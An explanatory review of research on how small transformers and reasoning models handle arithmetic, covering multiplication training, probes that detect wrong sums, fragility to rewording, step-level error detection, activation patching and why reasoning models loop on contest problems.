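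Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers from scratch to multiply two four-digit numbers. The models had two layers with four attention heads each, and wrote the ones digit first so they didn't have to work out carries in advance. With ordinary training on problems and answers, both a two-layer model and a larger 12-layer model got less than 1% of the products right.

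Another two-layer model trained on the same problems with the working written out. Each pass through the training data removed eight more tokens from the start of the working, until only the problem and the answer were left. This model got 100% right in a single forward pass per digit, with no written steps. Two layers are therefore enough for the task, and the first model failed because training didn't find the right weights.

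### What the failed model lacked

The ordinary model learned the two lowest digits and the highest one first, then the hundreds digit. It never learned the four digits from the thousands to the millions. To see why, the researchers changed one digit of the problem at a time and measured how much the score of each answer digit changed. In the successful model, the middle digits depended on the lower digits of the problem, as they should, but much of this dependence was missing in the ordinary model. A probe for the running sum tₖ was also far more accurate on the successful model.

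The successful model uses attention to organize the partial products. To write the hundreds digit of 2,347 × 5,618, it needs 7×6, 4×1 and 3×8. When it reads the 6, one head in the first layer attends to the 4 and the 1, and another to the 7 and the 6. When it reads the 8, heads attend to the 3 and the 8. Each position then holds information about pairs of digits that the model will need later. When the model writes the hundreds digit, heads in the second layer attend to those positions and collect the results. Bai and colleagues compare this arrangement to a tree.

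The first layer stores partial products only in a loose sense. A head that attends to two digits outputs a weighted average of their vectors. That average is enough to identify the pair 7 and 6, but a later step has to turn the pair into 42. The model's vectors for digits lie on circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10, much like the number vectors in GPT-J.

The researchers then repaired the ordinary model. They added a second training objective, in which two heads of the second layer had to predict the running sum at every digit:

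loss = (ordinary next-token loss) + λ × (average squared error in the predicted tₖ)

where λ sets the weight of the new term. With this change, the two-layer model got 99% of the products right without ever seeing written working. The repair is the best evidence for their explanation, since it supplies exactly the quantity that the failed model lacked. It does give the model a strong hint, because tₖ contains both the digit and the carry, and a developer would need a different hint for every task. The repaired model also contained a head that attended to all the necessary digits at once, so the tree isn't the only arrangement that works.

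These models are tiny, and not every larger model fails completely. Bai and colleagues cite an experiment by Yang and colleagues (2023) in which a fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter model levelled off at 95%. Pretraining or size evidently helps a lot, although a 12-layer model trained from scratch did no better than a 2-layer one. A chatbot that multiplies long numbers correctly may be writing out the steps or calling a calculator, so its answers alone don't show what it can do in one forward pass.

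*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes the explanation, arguing that the distant dependencies come from writing the two numbers in a single row. If a model instead receives a grid in which each cell holds the product of one digit from each number, the partial products for the same place lie along a diagonal, and carries only have to move to the next diagonal. A model that repeats a local step on this grid needs only 321 parameters. The paper says other researchers should have started from the task rather than the transformer.

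The layout does cause much of the difficulty, as the criticism says. But the grid tells the model which digits to multiply and where to keep the results, which the successful transformer had to learn. Language models receive numbers as a row of tokens, so the digits they need to combine are far apart. The thousands digit also depends on ten partial products in either layout.

### Detecting a wrong sum before the model writes it

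Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, tested whether probes could detect errors like these in the model's vectors before it answers, using sums of three-digit numbers. Simple probes could read both the answer the model was about to give and the correct answer, even when the two differed. Other probes predicted with over 90% accuracy whether the model's answer would be right.

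A probe could estimate the correct sum from these vectors even if the model had never computed it. The vectors also contain the two numbers being added, and part of each number's representation grows linearly, so the probe could combine those parts itself. The probe's success therefore doesn't establish that the model computed the right answer but failed to output it, though that explanation would fit the idea that GPT-J's mistakes arise when it converts the helix into an answer.

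The error detector's usefulness depends on how often the model makes mistakes. Llama 3.1 8B gets 98% of two-digit sums right, so a detector that always predicted success would be 98% accurate without finding any errors.

Probes trained on bare sums also worked as detectors on written solutions to grade-school word problems that need only addition. Sun and colleagues used the probes to choose which steps the model should redo. This improved the model's accuracy and changed few of the steps that were already correct.

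## Written solutions that fail after a rewording or a single wrong step

Models handle long calculations much better when they write out the steps, but a small change in a problem's wording or one wrong step in an otherwise sound solution can still change the answer. Researchers have studied both failures mostly in open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on problems that a schoolchild could solve.

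### Rewording a problem

Changing "Ana" to "Maria" in a math word problem, or "$5" to "5 dollars", doesn't change the answer. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) tested how often such changes make a model fail. They made 677 pairs of original and reworded problems from GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems. In 341 pairs they replaced the characters' names, and in 336 they changed the format of the numbers, for example from "60%" to "60 percent". Three models attempted both versions with greedy decoding, so random sampling couldn't cause a difference in their answers.

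A pair counts as a flip if the model gets the original right and the reworded version wrong:

| Model | All pairs | New names | New number format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% |

The flip rate doesn't count answers that change from wrong to right, so a high rate could mean that the answers are unstable rather than worse on average after rewording. With number formats, though, Mistral-7B must also have become less accurate. If 63.1% of the pairs went from right to wrong, at most 36.9% could have gone from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by at least 26 percentage points. For the other two models, the flip rates alone aren't enough to determine how much accuracy fell.

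### Restoring the original vectors

Han and colleagues used the logit lens to find the first layer at which the two versions of a problem had different top tokens. In Mistral-7B this happened at layer 9.1 on average for flips and at layer 11.6 for other pairs. The other two models showed the same pattern, with gaps of about two layers.

They then tried to repair each model's first 60 flips by activation patching. While the model read the reworded problem, they replaced its vectors at the positions where the prompts diverge with the vectors from the original, one layer at a time. This restored the right answer in 43 of 60 cases for Llama-3-8B, 3 for Mistral-7B and none for Qwen2.5-7B. They attribute the difference to how the effect of the rewording travels, through a narrow bottleneck in Llama and along many paths in the other two.

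But the low scores are hard to reconcile with the method. If the two prompts have the same length and differ at only a few tokens, inserting the original vectors just after the first layer almost recreates the original prompt, which the model answers correctly. Patching in that layer should therefore repair nearly every failure, even if the effects spread widely in later layers. A score of 0 out of 60 suggests that the patches missed part of the difference, perhaps because the rewording changed the number of tokens and shifted everything after it. The three models also split text into tokens differently, which may explain part of the gap between their scores.

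An ablation experiment raises a similar doubt. Switching off a single MLP layer corrected 29 of Qwen's 60 failures, and switching off a single attention layer corrected 24. Removing a layer gives the model no information about the original wording, so in many of these cases the model may have been so close to the right answer that any disturbance could correct it. Some repairs would also succeed by chance, because there were 28 layers to try for each failure.

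### Localized, distributed and entangled failures

Han and colleagues derived three types of failure from these results. A model's failures are localized if patching repairs more than half of them. If patching repairs fewer than a tenth, the failures are distributed when removing attention repairs more of them than removing MLP layers does, and entangled when removing MLP layers repairs more. By these definitions, Llama's failures are localized, Mistral's are distributed and Qwen's are entangled.

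Each label describes a whole model rather than its individual failures. Llama's failures count as localized even though patching didn't repair 17 of the 60. The distinction between distributed and entangled depends on a gap of six problems in Mistral and five in the other model, and gaps that small could easily arise by chance. In Mistral, removing attention repaired 27 failures and removing MLP layers repaired 21.

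The researchers tested the labels by checking whether they predicted how hard the failures were to repair. They calculated the average difference between a model's vectors for the original and reworded problems, and added it as a correction when the model read a reworded problem. This repaired 12.2% of Llama's failures, 7.2% of Qwen's and 5.2% of Mistral's. Retraining a few layers gave similar rates, and a ROME edit, tried on Qwen, made its answers slightly worse. The localized failures were the easiest to repair, as predicted, but with only three models this had a one-in-three chance of happening by luck. Even in Llama, the average correction worked far less often than patching, which supplies the vectors for the particular problem.

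The researchers also proposed an index to predict which pairs will flip. Let D be the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the logit-lens predictions for the two versions at a given layer. It measures how much two probability distributions differ, from 0 when they are identical to about 0.69 when they don't overlap. The index counts how often this difference grows:

index = (layer-to-layer steps in which D rises) / (all such steps after the first divergence)

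If D is 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.4 in five successive layers, it rises in three of the four steps, so the index is 0.75. In Mistral, the index averaged 0.616 for flips and 0.545 for other pairs.

A standard measure of such an index is the AUC, the probability that the index is higher for a random pair that flipped than for a random pair that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect index gives 1. The AUC was 0.679 for Mistral, 0.593 for Llama and 0.560 for Qwen. For Qwen, the first layer of divergence was a better predictor. The index is therefore weak even as a detector. It also requires both versions of the problem, and anyone who has both can compare the model's two answers directly.

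### A graph for every step

Rewording experiments compare two whole solutions. To find out where a single solution goes wrong, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, examined each written step in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their method has four stages:

1. They replace each MLP layer with a transcoder, a network trained to produce nearly the same output from a small number of sparse features. Each transcoder has 131,072 features, of which at most 128 are active at once.
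2. At the last token of each written step, they build an attribution graph from the active features.
3. They keep the part of the graph that accounts for about 80% of the influence on the output and summarize it in statistics, such as how many features are active, how strongly, in which layers, and how densely they are connected.
4. They train a classifier to predict from these statistics whether the step is correct.

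The classifier doesn't use the meaning of any feature. It might learn that wrong steps tend to involve fewer strong features, but not that a feature for multiplication is active at the wrong moment.

To collect training data, Zhao and colleagues had the model solve arithmetic expressions, logical expressions made of "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not", and problems from GSM8K. A larger model judged each step. A program also checked the steps for the arithmetic and logical expressions, and the researchers kept only the steps on which the program and the larger model agreed. They discarded every step after the first error, because a later step can be correct arithmetic on a wrong number.

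A model can recover from its first wrong line by noticing the error and correcting it. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) instead measures whether a solution is still recoverable at a given point, using the share of many continuations from that point that reach the right answer. Some solutions remain recoverable until a particular step, after which every continuation fails. That step may come later than the first wrong line, so this criterion and the graph method can give different locations for the failure in the same solution.

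The table shows the classifier's AUC, with each row giving the tasks on which it trained and each column the task on which the researchers tested it:

| Trained on | Arithmetic | Logic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Logic | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| GSM8K | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| All three | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Best method used for comparison | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.63 |

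When a classifier is trained and tested on the same task, the graphs separate right from wrong steps better than any other method in the comparison. But a classifier trained on one task usually does poorly on another, and two of the scores are worse than guessing. Evidently, no single pattern marks an error in reasoning. Training on all three tasks nearly restores the best scores for arithmetic and GSM8K, so one classifier can learn several patterns.

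Even a classifier with the arithmetic score of 0.92 would raise many false alarms, because only 1.2% of the arithmetic steps are wrong. If it were set to catch 95% of wrong steps, then out of 1,000 steps it would find about 11 of the 12 wrong ones but also flag about 366 correct ones. At the same setting on GSM8K, where 6.6% of steps are wrong, it would find about 63 of the 66 wrong steps and flag 744 of the 934 correct ones. The method also requires a new graph for every step, and the researchers present it as a scientific instrument rather than a practical checker.

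The graph is built at the last token of a step, when the model has already written the result, so an unusual graph could be an effect of the error rather than its cause. When Zhao and colleagues built the graphs just before each step instead, the AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.86 on arithmetic and from 0.76 to 0.69 on logic, and stayed at 0.70 on GSM8K. Most of the signal is present before the model makes the mistake. It could still reflect the difficulty of the step rather than a fault in the computation, since models make more errors on difficult steps.

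### Changing one feature

The researchers went beyond detection in two examples. In the first, the model had to evaluate

7 × ((5 + 9) + 7)

The model correctly wrote 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied 7 by 14 to get 98 and added 7 to get 105. It should have added the 7 before multiplying, which gives 7 × 21 = 147. Every line it wrote is correct arithmetic, so a detector for wrong sums would miss the mistake.

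The classifier flagged the second step, and the graph contained a very active last-layer feature that the researchers associated with multiplication. When they set this feature to zero and let the model continue from the same point, it wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and 7 × 21 = 147.

The second example was −(5 + (4 × 9)). The model computed the 41 inside the brackets but treated the minus sign as a subtraction from −1, which gave −42. When the researchers strengthened a multiplication feature, the model multiplied 41 by −1 and got −41.

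Changing either feature can change the outcome, but the evidence is two hand-picked successes, with no success rate for the method. In the first example, the feature was in the last layer, where it acts almost directly on the next word. Turning it off may do little more than make "Multiply" less likely, so that the model writes "Add" instead. This corrects the solution without explaining why the model was about to multiply before finishing the brackets. To explain that, researchers would have to trace the multiplication feature back to the earlier features that activated it and show that changing those also corrects the step. The method has fairly strong support as a detector of errors in arithmetic, but only these two examples suggest that it can explain them.

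### Patching along a solution

A classifier can flag a wrong step without showing whether the final answer depends on it. To test this, a researcher can copy vectors from a run where the model writes out a solution into one where it answers immediately. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, did this with Qwen2.5-0.5B on 32 simple word problems. They copied the output of one attention head at one written token into the immediate-answer run, just after the words "The answer is", and repeated this for every head and token.

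No single head had much effect, so the researchers grouped the written tokens by part of speech, picked the three most effective heads for each group, and patched them all at once. The divergence between the direct run's predictions and those made after a written solution fell by a little over a third, from 0.3865 to 0.2415. Random vectors didn't produce this effect, but vectors from the solution to a different problem produced a weaker version of it, so part of what the heads transferred was not specific to the problem's numbers.

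Switching off the selected heads while the model wrote its solutions cut its right answers from 21 out of 32 to none. Switching off the same number of random heads left 12. But heads chosen for their response to random vectors mattered nearly as much, since switching them off left only 4. Switching off the selected heads also cut right answers from 11 to 3 on bare equations, where the model doesn't write any steps. Dura and colleagues therefore conclude that the heads also support formatting and calculation, among other things.

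The experiment shows that information from written solutions can influence the answer. It doesn't show which steps matter, because grouping by part of speech combines a number in the first line with a number in the last.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, studied three reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They found that some attention heads in the middle layers follow the reasoning in order while the model writes the final answer. Their attention often moves forward through the reasoning until it reaches a word such as "wait" or "alternatively", where the model begins to check its work or try another approach.

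A model can attend to a token without its answer depending on that token, so the researchers also used activation patching. They paired questions such as "Considering sides of pentagon, which is correct: 5 or 6?" with the same question about a hexagon. In one run, they replaced the vector at the token where the reasoning states its conclusion with the corresponding vector from the other run. This shifted the model's preference between the answers by up to about 0.5, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model favors the other answer as strongly as in the other run. If the two runs start with equally strong, opposite preferences, a shift of 0.5 leaves the model favoring neither answer.

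Patching the reasoning token worked in the lower and middle layers. In the layers where its effect faded, patching the tokens just before the final answer began to work, which suggests that attention in those layers moves the conclusion from the reasoning token to these later tokens. The effect was stronger when the reasoning and the answer used the same formatting around the number, a repetition that induction heads could use. This is good causal evidence that the final answer depends partly on the conclusion stated in the reasoning. It provides much less evidence about the steps that led to that conclusion, because the model could copy the conclusion without using them again.

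### Correct steps that the answer doesn't use

If the answer relies mainly on a stated conclusion, an earlier correct step can lose its influence as soon as a later line leaves it out. An example from Zhang and colleagues shows how this might happen. A distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters had to simplify

4(3r³ + 5r − 6) − 6(2r³ − r² + 4r)

and write the result as Ar² + Br + C. The right answer is 6r² − 4r − 24, but the model gave 6r² − 4r. In its reasoning it had combined the terms into 0r³ + 6r² − 4r and correctly remarked that 0r³ is zero and can be ignored. It later wrote that C is 0. One of the heads that follow the reasoning attended strongly to the remark about 0r³ at that point, and the researchers conclude that the model wrongly applied the remark to the constant term.

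The written solution suggests a simpler explanation. The combined expression had already lost the −24, so "C is 0" follows from it without any confusion. After writing "Wait", the model checked its answer against its own shortened expression instead of the original problem. Even if it had correctly multiplied 4 by −6 earlier, the result no longer affected the answer. Attention weights alone can't decide between the two explanations, but blocking the head's attention to the remark could help.

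A model can also answer wrongly when its vectors still contain correct information, because something else outweighs it. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026) took vectors from written solutions to GSM8K problems and inserted them into runs where the model answered the same question directly. For all but six problems, at least one vector made the model answer correctly, even though many of the written solutions had ended in a wrong answer.

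A simplified example shows how both results are possible. Suppose that, when the model is about to answer, attention puts a weight of 0.6 on a line that supports 98 and a weight of 0.3 on one that supports 147. If each line raises the score of its number in proportion to its weight, the model answers 98. Inserting only the second line's vector into a direct run leaves out the support for 98, so the model answers 147. The correct vector was already present in the failed solution, but it had too little influence on the answer. Mehrafarin and colleagues similarly propose that correct information appears in failing solutions but doesn't consistently reach later steps or dominate them.

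As with back-patching, some of these successes may be luck, because the researchers could try every position and layer, or 6,400 vectors for a 200-token solution in a 32-layer model. The share of vectors that succeed is more informative. When a correct solution is compared with an incorrect one, the correct one has the higher share 82% of the time. Some of this difference is unsurprising, since a correct solution usually states the right answer near the end, where a patch can pick it up.

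*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) then compares the vectors that produce the right answer with those that don't. A linear probe can tell the two groups apart from a single vector, so the successes aren't entirely due to chance. Training the probe requires the right answers, but the trained probe can predict whether a vector will work without them. It can identify a vector that would help, but it doesn't show why the model failed to use it.

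## Reasoning models that repeat themselves on contest problems

In Problem I-7 of the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students, the letters A to L are divided at random into six pairs. Each pair forms a two-letter word with its letters in alphabetical order. The task is to find the probability that the alphabetically last of the six words contains G. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave this problem to OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small open reasoning model, with greedy decoding.

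The model found the right formula for the number of ways to pair the letters, which gives 10,395. It then wrote several times that each word has its two letters in order, restated the question, started on the pairs that contain G, and went back to the order of the letters. From then on it only repeated that the word is the same as the sorted pair.

The repeated statement is true but doesn't help. If G comes first in the last word, no two of the letters H to L can share a pair, which leaves 5 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 1,800 pairings. If G comes second, the word must be FG, which gives 120 more pairings. The probability is 1,920/10,395, or 128/693.

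The same model got stuck differently on Problem I-5, which asks about the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. It correctly worked out that the digits in the even positions must add up to 18. It then set aside the last digit, E, but still required the other three to add up to 18 instead of 18 − E. That would make E zero, which isn't one of the allowed digits. The model noticed the contradiction and worked through the problem again, but it made the same mistake and reached the same contradiction several more times.

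Pipis and colleagues cut both solutions off where the trouble began and had QwQ-32B continue them. QwQ-32B is the larger "teacher" model whose solutions OpenThinker3, the "student", had learned from. On I-7, the teacher avoided the loop in all five greedy continuations, while the student looped in all five of its own. The researchers also sampled 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7 and had GPT-5 check them. GPT-5 found a useful new idea in 34 of the teacher's continuations and 1 of the student's. On I-5, all 50 of the teacher's continuations corrected the mistake, compared with 19 of the student's.

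The student eventually moved on from the contradiction in I-5, but then got stuck listing sets of three digits that add up to 17. When the teacher took over at that later point, it also looped in all five greedy continuations. Either this step is also hard for the teacher, or the confused text it had to continue made it more likely to loop.

### How often models loop

Pipis and colleagues count a solution as looping if the same 30-gram (30 consecutive units of text) appears at least 20 times. This strict rule avoids counting harmless repetition. If ten repeats of a 10-gram were enough, QwQ-32B's looping rate would rise from 4% to 49%. But when they inspected solutions that only the looser rule flagged, nearly all were harmless, such as one that used the same algebraic expression many times.

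The table shows how often models looped on the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025 with greedy decoding:

| Model | Parameters | Solutions that loop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 1.5 billion | 76% |
| Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 7 billion | 49% |
| Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 32 billion | 37% |
| OpenThinker3 | 1.5 billion | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 | 7 billion | 10% |
| QwQ-32B, the teacher of OpenThinker3 | 32 billion | 4% |

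Looping also depends on how hard the problem is. The researchers ranked the problems in each contest by how often a model solved them at a temperature of 0.8. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its attempts at the hardest third and 13% at the easiest third. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning models were the exception and looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then got stuck repeating that they would present it, which can only happen on problems they solve.

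Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of loops, because a student that had copied its teacher perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher does. This reasoning is sound, but the students in the table are also much smaller than their teacher, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of distillation and size. Training affects looping independently of size, since two models with 1.5 billion parameters looped at rates of 76% and 30%.

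### When an easy step beats a hard one

A student could loop even if its teacher usually makes progress. Suppose that at some point in a solution the teacher restates a known fact with probability p and otherwise takes the step that makes progress. There are n equally common kinds of situation, each with its own right step. The student can't tell them apart, so it has to use the same probabilities in all of them, q₀ for restating and q₁ to qₙ for the n possible steps.

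In a situation where step i is right, the student's average training penalty is

−p ln q₀ − (1 − p) ln qᵢ

Averaging over the n situations gives

loss = −p ln q₀ − ((1 − p)/n) Σᵢ ln qᵢ

Training makes this as small as possible while the probabilities add up to 1. With a Lagrange multiplier μ for that constraint, the minimum satisfies

p/q₀ = μ and (1 − p)/(n qᵢ) = μ

so q₀ = p/μ and qᵢ = (1 − p)/(nμ). These add up to 1/μ, so μ must be 1, and

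q₀ = p, qᵢ = (1 − p)/n

The student learns the exact probability p that the teacher restates a fact, but it splits the probability of making progress, 1 − p, equally between n possible steps. If p = 0.3 and n = 3, each step gets 0.7/3 ≈ 0.23, so greedy decoding restates the fact. If n = 2, each step gets 0.35, so greedy decoding takes one of the steps instead. Greedy decoding restates the fact whenever n is greater than (1 − p)/p, which is about 2.3 when p = 0.3.

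Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion. The name is a little misleading, because nothing in the derivation penalizes risk. The student's probabilities are the best it can have if it can't tell the situations apart.

The result covers only one decision. To get a loop, we also have to assume that restating a fact leaves the student with much the same decision. A transformer's input includes the restatement, so it could respond differently the next time, and the researchers needed an experiment to find out whether real networks get stuck this way.

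### The star-graph experiment

Pipis and colleagues built a task in which they could list every possible next step, which nobody can do for a contest solution. Each problem describes a graph with a start node, a central node next to it, and five branches leading out from the central node. The model has to walk from the start to a goal at the end of one branch. The graphs resemble those that Noroozizadeh and colleagues made transformers memorize, but here each prompt contains a new one.

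Only the choice of branch is hard, because every other node has just one edge leading onwards. In the training walks, each move goes towards the goal with probability 0.7 and back to the start with probability 0.3. If the model can't tell the five branches apart, it should give each one a probability of 0.7/5 = 0.14 at the centre. This is less than the 0.3 for going back to the start, so greedy decoding should send it back.

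A 12-layer transformer with about 85 million parameters did much of what this predicts. On graphs with long branches, it often bounced between the start and the centre under greedy decoding. It reached the goal only 5.5% of the time, although picking a branch at random would have succeeded 20% of the time. With shorter branches, the same kind of model learned to choose the right one and stopped looping. (These are corrected results. The researchers retrained the models after learning of an error in how they had handled padding tokens.)

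The researchers then varied the model's size in a version of the short-branch task with more node labels. The 12-layer model never looped under greedy decoding, a 2-layer model returned from the centre to the start about 10 times per walk, and a 1-layer model did so about 53 times. Because the researchers changed the difficulty and the model's size directly, the experiment is good causal evidence that a hard step next to an easy repetition can produce loops. The evidence that this happened on Problem I-7 is weaker. The teacher was much more likely than the student to make progress from the same text, as the explanation predicts, but the researchers couldn't measure how the student divided its probability among the possible steps.

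### Making the same mistake again

A model can also loop when no step is hard to learn. In a second version of the task, each training walk takes a random branch, follows it to the end, and returns to the start if the branch was wrong. A model that learned this perfectly would give each of the five branches a probability of 0.2. A trained model is slightly off and might give one branch 0.22 and another 0.19. Under greedy decoding, even a tiny difference in probability can send the model down the same wrong branch many times.

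In the experiment, greedy decoding reached the goal 44% of the time, and the model visited its favourite branch about 12 times per walk on average. At every higher temperature tested, it reached the goal about 99% of the time.

The model's preferences persist even for a branch it hasn't just chosen, which suggests that it doesn't favour a branch simply because it has taken it before. Between consecutive visits to the centre, the top-ranked branch stayed the same 80% of the time, and the second-ranked branch, which greedy decoding doesn't take, stayed the same 60% of the time. Both figures would be about 20% if the order changed at random. Pipis and colleagues describe this as a bias of transformers towards errors that are correlated over time. A network with no memory of its path would do even worse, reaching the goal only 20% of the time, because its preferences would never change.

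Changing the training data solved the problem. The researchers lowered the probability of each branch already visited by 0.1 and divided the difference among the unvisited ones. A model trained on these walks never revisited a branch under greedy decoding and always reached the goal. This suggests that it might help to give students more examples in which the teacher tries something new after a failure, but the researchers did not test this on a real reasoning model.

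Problem I-5 differs from this version in that the teacher strongly preferred the step that corrected the mistake. A third version, with ten branches, is closer to Problem I-5. The training walks choose the right branch half of the time and each of four wrong branches with probability 0.5/4 = 0.125. At first the student can't tell the branches apart. After it has gone down a wrong branch and come back, it can recognize that branch, which the training walks would choose again with probability 0.125. It can only spread the remaining 0.875 evenly over the other nine, which gives each about 0.097.

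The branch that has just failed is now the most likely choice because it is the only one the student can identify, so greedy decoding takes it again. Greedy decoding reached the goal in 15% of these walks, compared with 80% at a temperature of 1. The calculation may explain that result, but it doesn't measure what the network computed.

### Why temperature is only a partial remedy

A higher temperature makes a model choose less likely steps more often, so it can break both kinds of loop. All the open reasoning models that Pipis and colleagues tested looped less as the temperature rose. But raising the temperature doesn't improve what the student has learned. In the example with three possible steps, the student takes the right one only 23% of the time at a temperature of 1, whereas the teacher takes it 70% of the time. If they can return after every wrong choice, the student needs about 4.3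 attempts on average and the teacher about 1.4.

Raising the temperature has the same drawback on the star graphs. When the training walks sometimes explored wrong branches, the student's walks at a temperature of 1 averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect student. In the version with no hard choice, where the student's errors were small, the two lengths were almost equal. The OpenThinker3 students also wrote longer solutions than their teacher at high temperatures, even though most of the looping had stopped. Raising the temperature is therefore a reasonable fix when the student's errors are small, but when they are large, the solutions end but are longer than necessary.

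It may also work less well once a loop is under way. In both AIME solutions, the probability of the most likely next token rose towards 1 after the final loop began. To see how this could arise, the researchers made one in a thousand training walks a pure loop between the start and the centre. At a temperature of 0.2, the average number of returns to the start rose from about 6 to 34. The model had learned that a walk that has repeated many times is probably one of those loops. Ordinary training text also contains some long repetitions, which could have the same effect.

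### Number loops and statement loops

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) use problems meant to provoke loops. Their test, LoopBench, has 700 problems of seven kinds. Some involve computing hundreds of digits of a square root or a long division, while others are logic puzzles, path-planning problems or versions of the Tower of Hanoi. The instructions require the model to write out every step.

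The researchers distinguish two kinds of loop. In a number loop, a model repeats a group of digits for more than 500 tokens. In a statement loop, it repeats one or more sentences. On a puzzle about who is lying, for example, Qwen3-32B found two solutions. Because such puzzles usually have only one, it decided it must have made a mistake and kept announcing another approach.

Some number loops begin as correct answers. The decimal expansion of 1/193 repeats every 192 digits, so a model asked for 250 digits should start repeating itself, and its only error is continuing past 250. The rule can even penalize a fully correct answer. In one published example, the model must give 700 decimal digits of √99,980,001, which is exactly 9,999. The correct answer has 700 zeros after the decimal point, so a model that writes one digit per token would be counted as looping. The paper describes a 500-digit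 limit that should have prevented this, so the example may be a rare mistake.

Number loops occurred in models of every type. Statement loops were much more common in reasoning models. At a temperature of 0.6, they made up 4% to 45% of the open reasoning models' answers, but no more than 3% of the answers from models without reasoning training. This fits the idea that models learn to go back and restate things by training on solutions that often do so.

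A higher temperature usually reduced looping on LoopBench as well. When the temperature rose from 0.1 to 1 in Phi-4-reasoning, statement loops fell from 33% to 9%, but number loops rose from 20% to 39%.

The commercial models looped less often than most open reasoning models. These are the rates that Duan and colleagues reported in January 2026, with reasoning switched on and the companies' default settings:

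| Model | Number loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 11.0% | 1.3% |
| Qwen-Plus | 14.0% | 1.1% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 15.0% | 1.1% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 18.6% | 4.9% |

On AIME 2025, only DeepSeek-Reasoner looped, at a rate of one problem in 30. The rates come from an older generation of models on problems chosen to cause trouble, so we can't use them to estimate how often the strongest systems of late 2026 loop in ordinary use.

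### Whether larger models loop less

Pipis and colleagues found less looping in larger models, but Duan and colleagues report no significant relationship between looping and size. Their own results are more complicated than that. The table compares two families of models on LoopBench at a temperature of 0.6:

| Model | Number loops | Statement loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1, 7B | 17% | 45% | 62% |
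| Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1, 14B | 19% | 37% | 56% |
| Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1, 32B | 14% | 36% | 50% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 19% | 10% | 29% |
| Qwen3, 14B | 22% | 5% | 27% |
| Qwen3, 32B | 26% | 4% | 31% |

The smallest model in each family has the most statement loops. Number loops don't follow this pattern, and in Qwen3 they become more common as the models get larger. Both findings also hold at temperatures of 0.1 and 1. The two studies' results therefore agree about the distilled Qwen models, and much of the remaining disagreement comes from adding the two kinds of loop together. AIME problems rarely require long strings of digits, so a test based on them is likely to produce mainly statement loops, which become rarer as models get larger.

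Comparing models from different families also makes the effect of size hard to see. A version of Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek distilled from a later R1 looped on only 15% of LoopBench, far less than the older distilled model with 32 billion parameters. So training can matter more than size, and distilled models don't always loop a lot. Size may still make a difference between models with the same training.

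Decoding settings explain some of the gap between the two studies' looping rates. Pipis and colleagues used greedy decoding without a repetition penalty, which would have lowered the scores of tokens the model had already written. Duan and colleagues applied a mild penalty to the open models and used temperatures of 0.1 or higher. The 32-billion-parameter distilled model looped in 37% of its AIME solutions in the first study and 10% in the second. The studies also defined loops differently and used partly different problems, so this difference can't be attributed to the penalty alone.

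### What happens inside a loop

Duan and colleagues looked inside two open models, mainly the distilled Qwen with 14 billion parameters. When a loop began, the model suddenly assigned almost all the probability to one token at each step. They also compared the model's internal vectors at the same word in successive repetitions, for example at a "But" that opened a paragraph. The vectors grew more alike with each cycle until their cosine similarity was nearly 1. Simple classifiers distinguished looping text from normal reasoning with more than 99% accuracy.

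They call this a collapse of the model's internal state. The change is real, but we should expect it in any text that repeats. When the same word follows thousands of identical tokens, the network receives almost the same input each time, so its vectors are almost the same too. The similarity therefore doesn't show what caused the loop. The classifiers' high accuracy is also less impressive than it sounds, because one could detect the repetition by reading the text.

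A more informative finding is that the models repeat meaning before they repeat words. The researchers averaged the last-layer vectors of each sentence and sorted the sentences into 200 clusters by similarity. In the examples they show, the solution begins to cycle through the same few clusters while the wording of its sentences still varies. Similarly, the solution to Problem I-7 contains many paraphrases of one fact before it begins repeating the same sentence.

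The clusters may make the reasoning at that stage look more circular than it is. One cluster contains "Wait, let me think differently" and "Wait, maybe I misread the problem", which both express doubt but could introduce different ideas. A model that returns to this cluster is expressing doubt again, but it may not be repeating the same argument.

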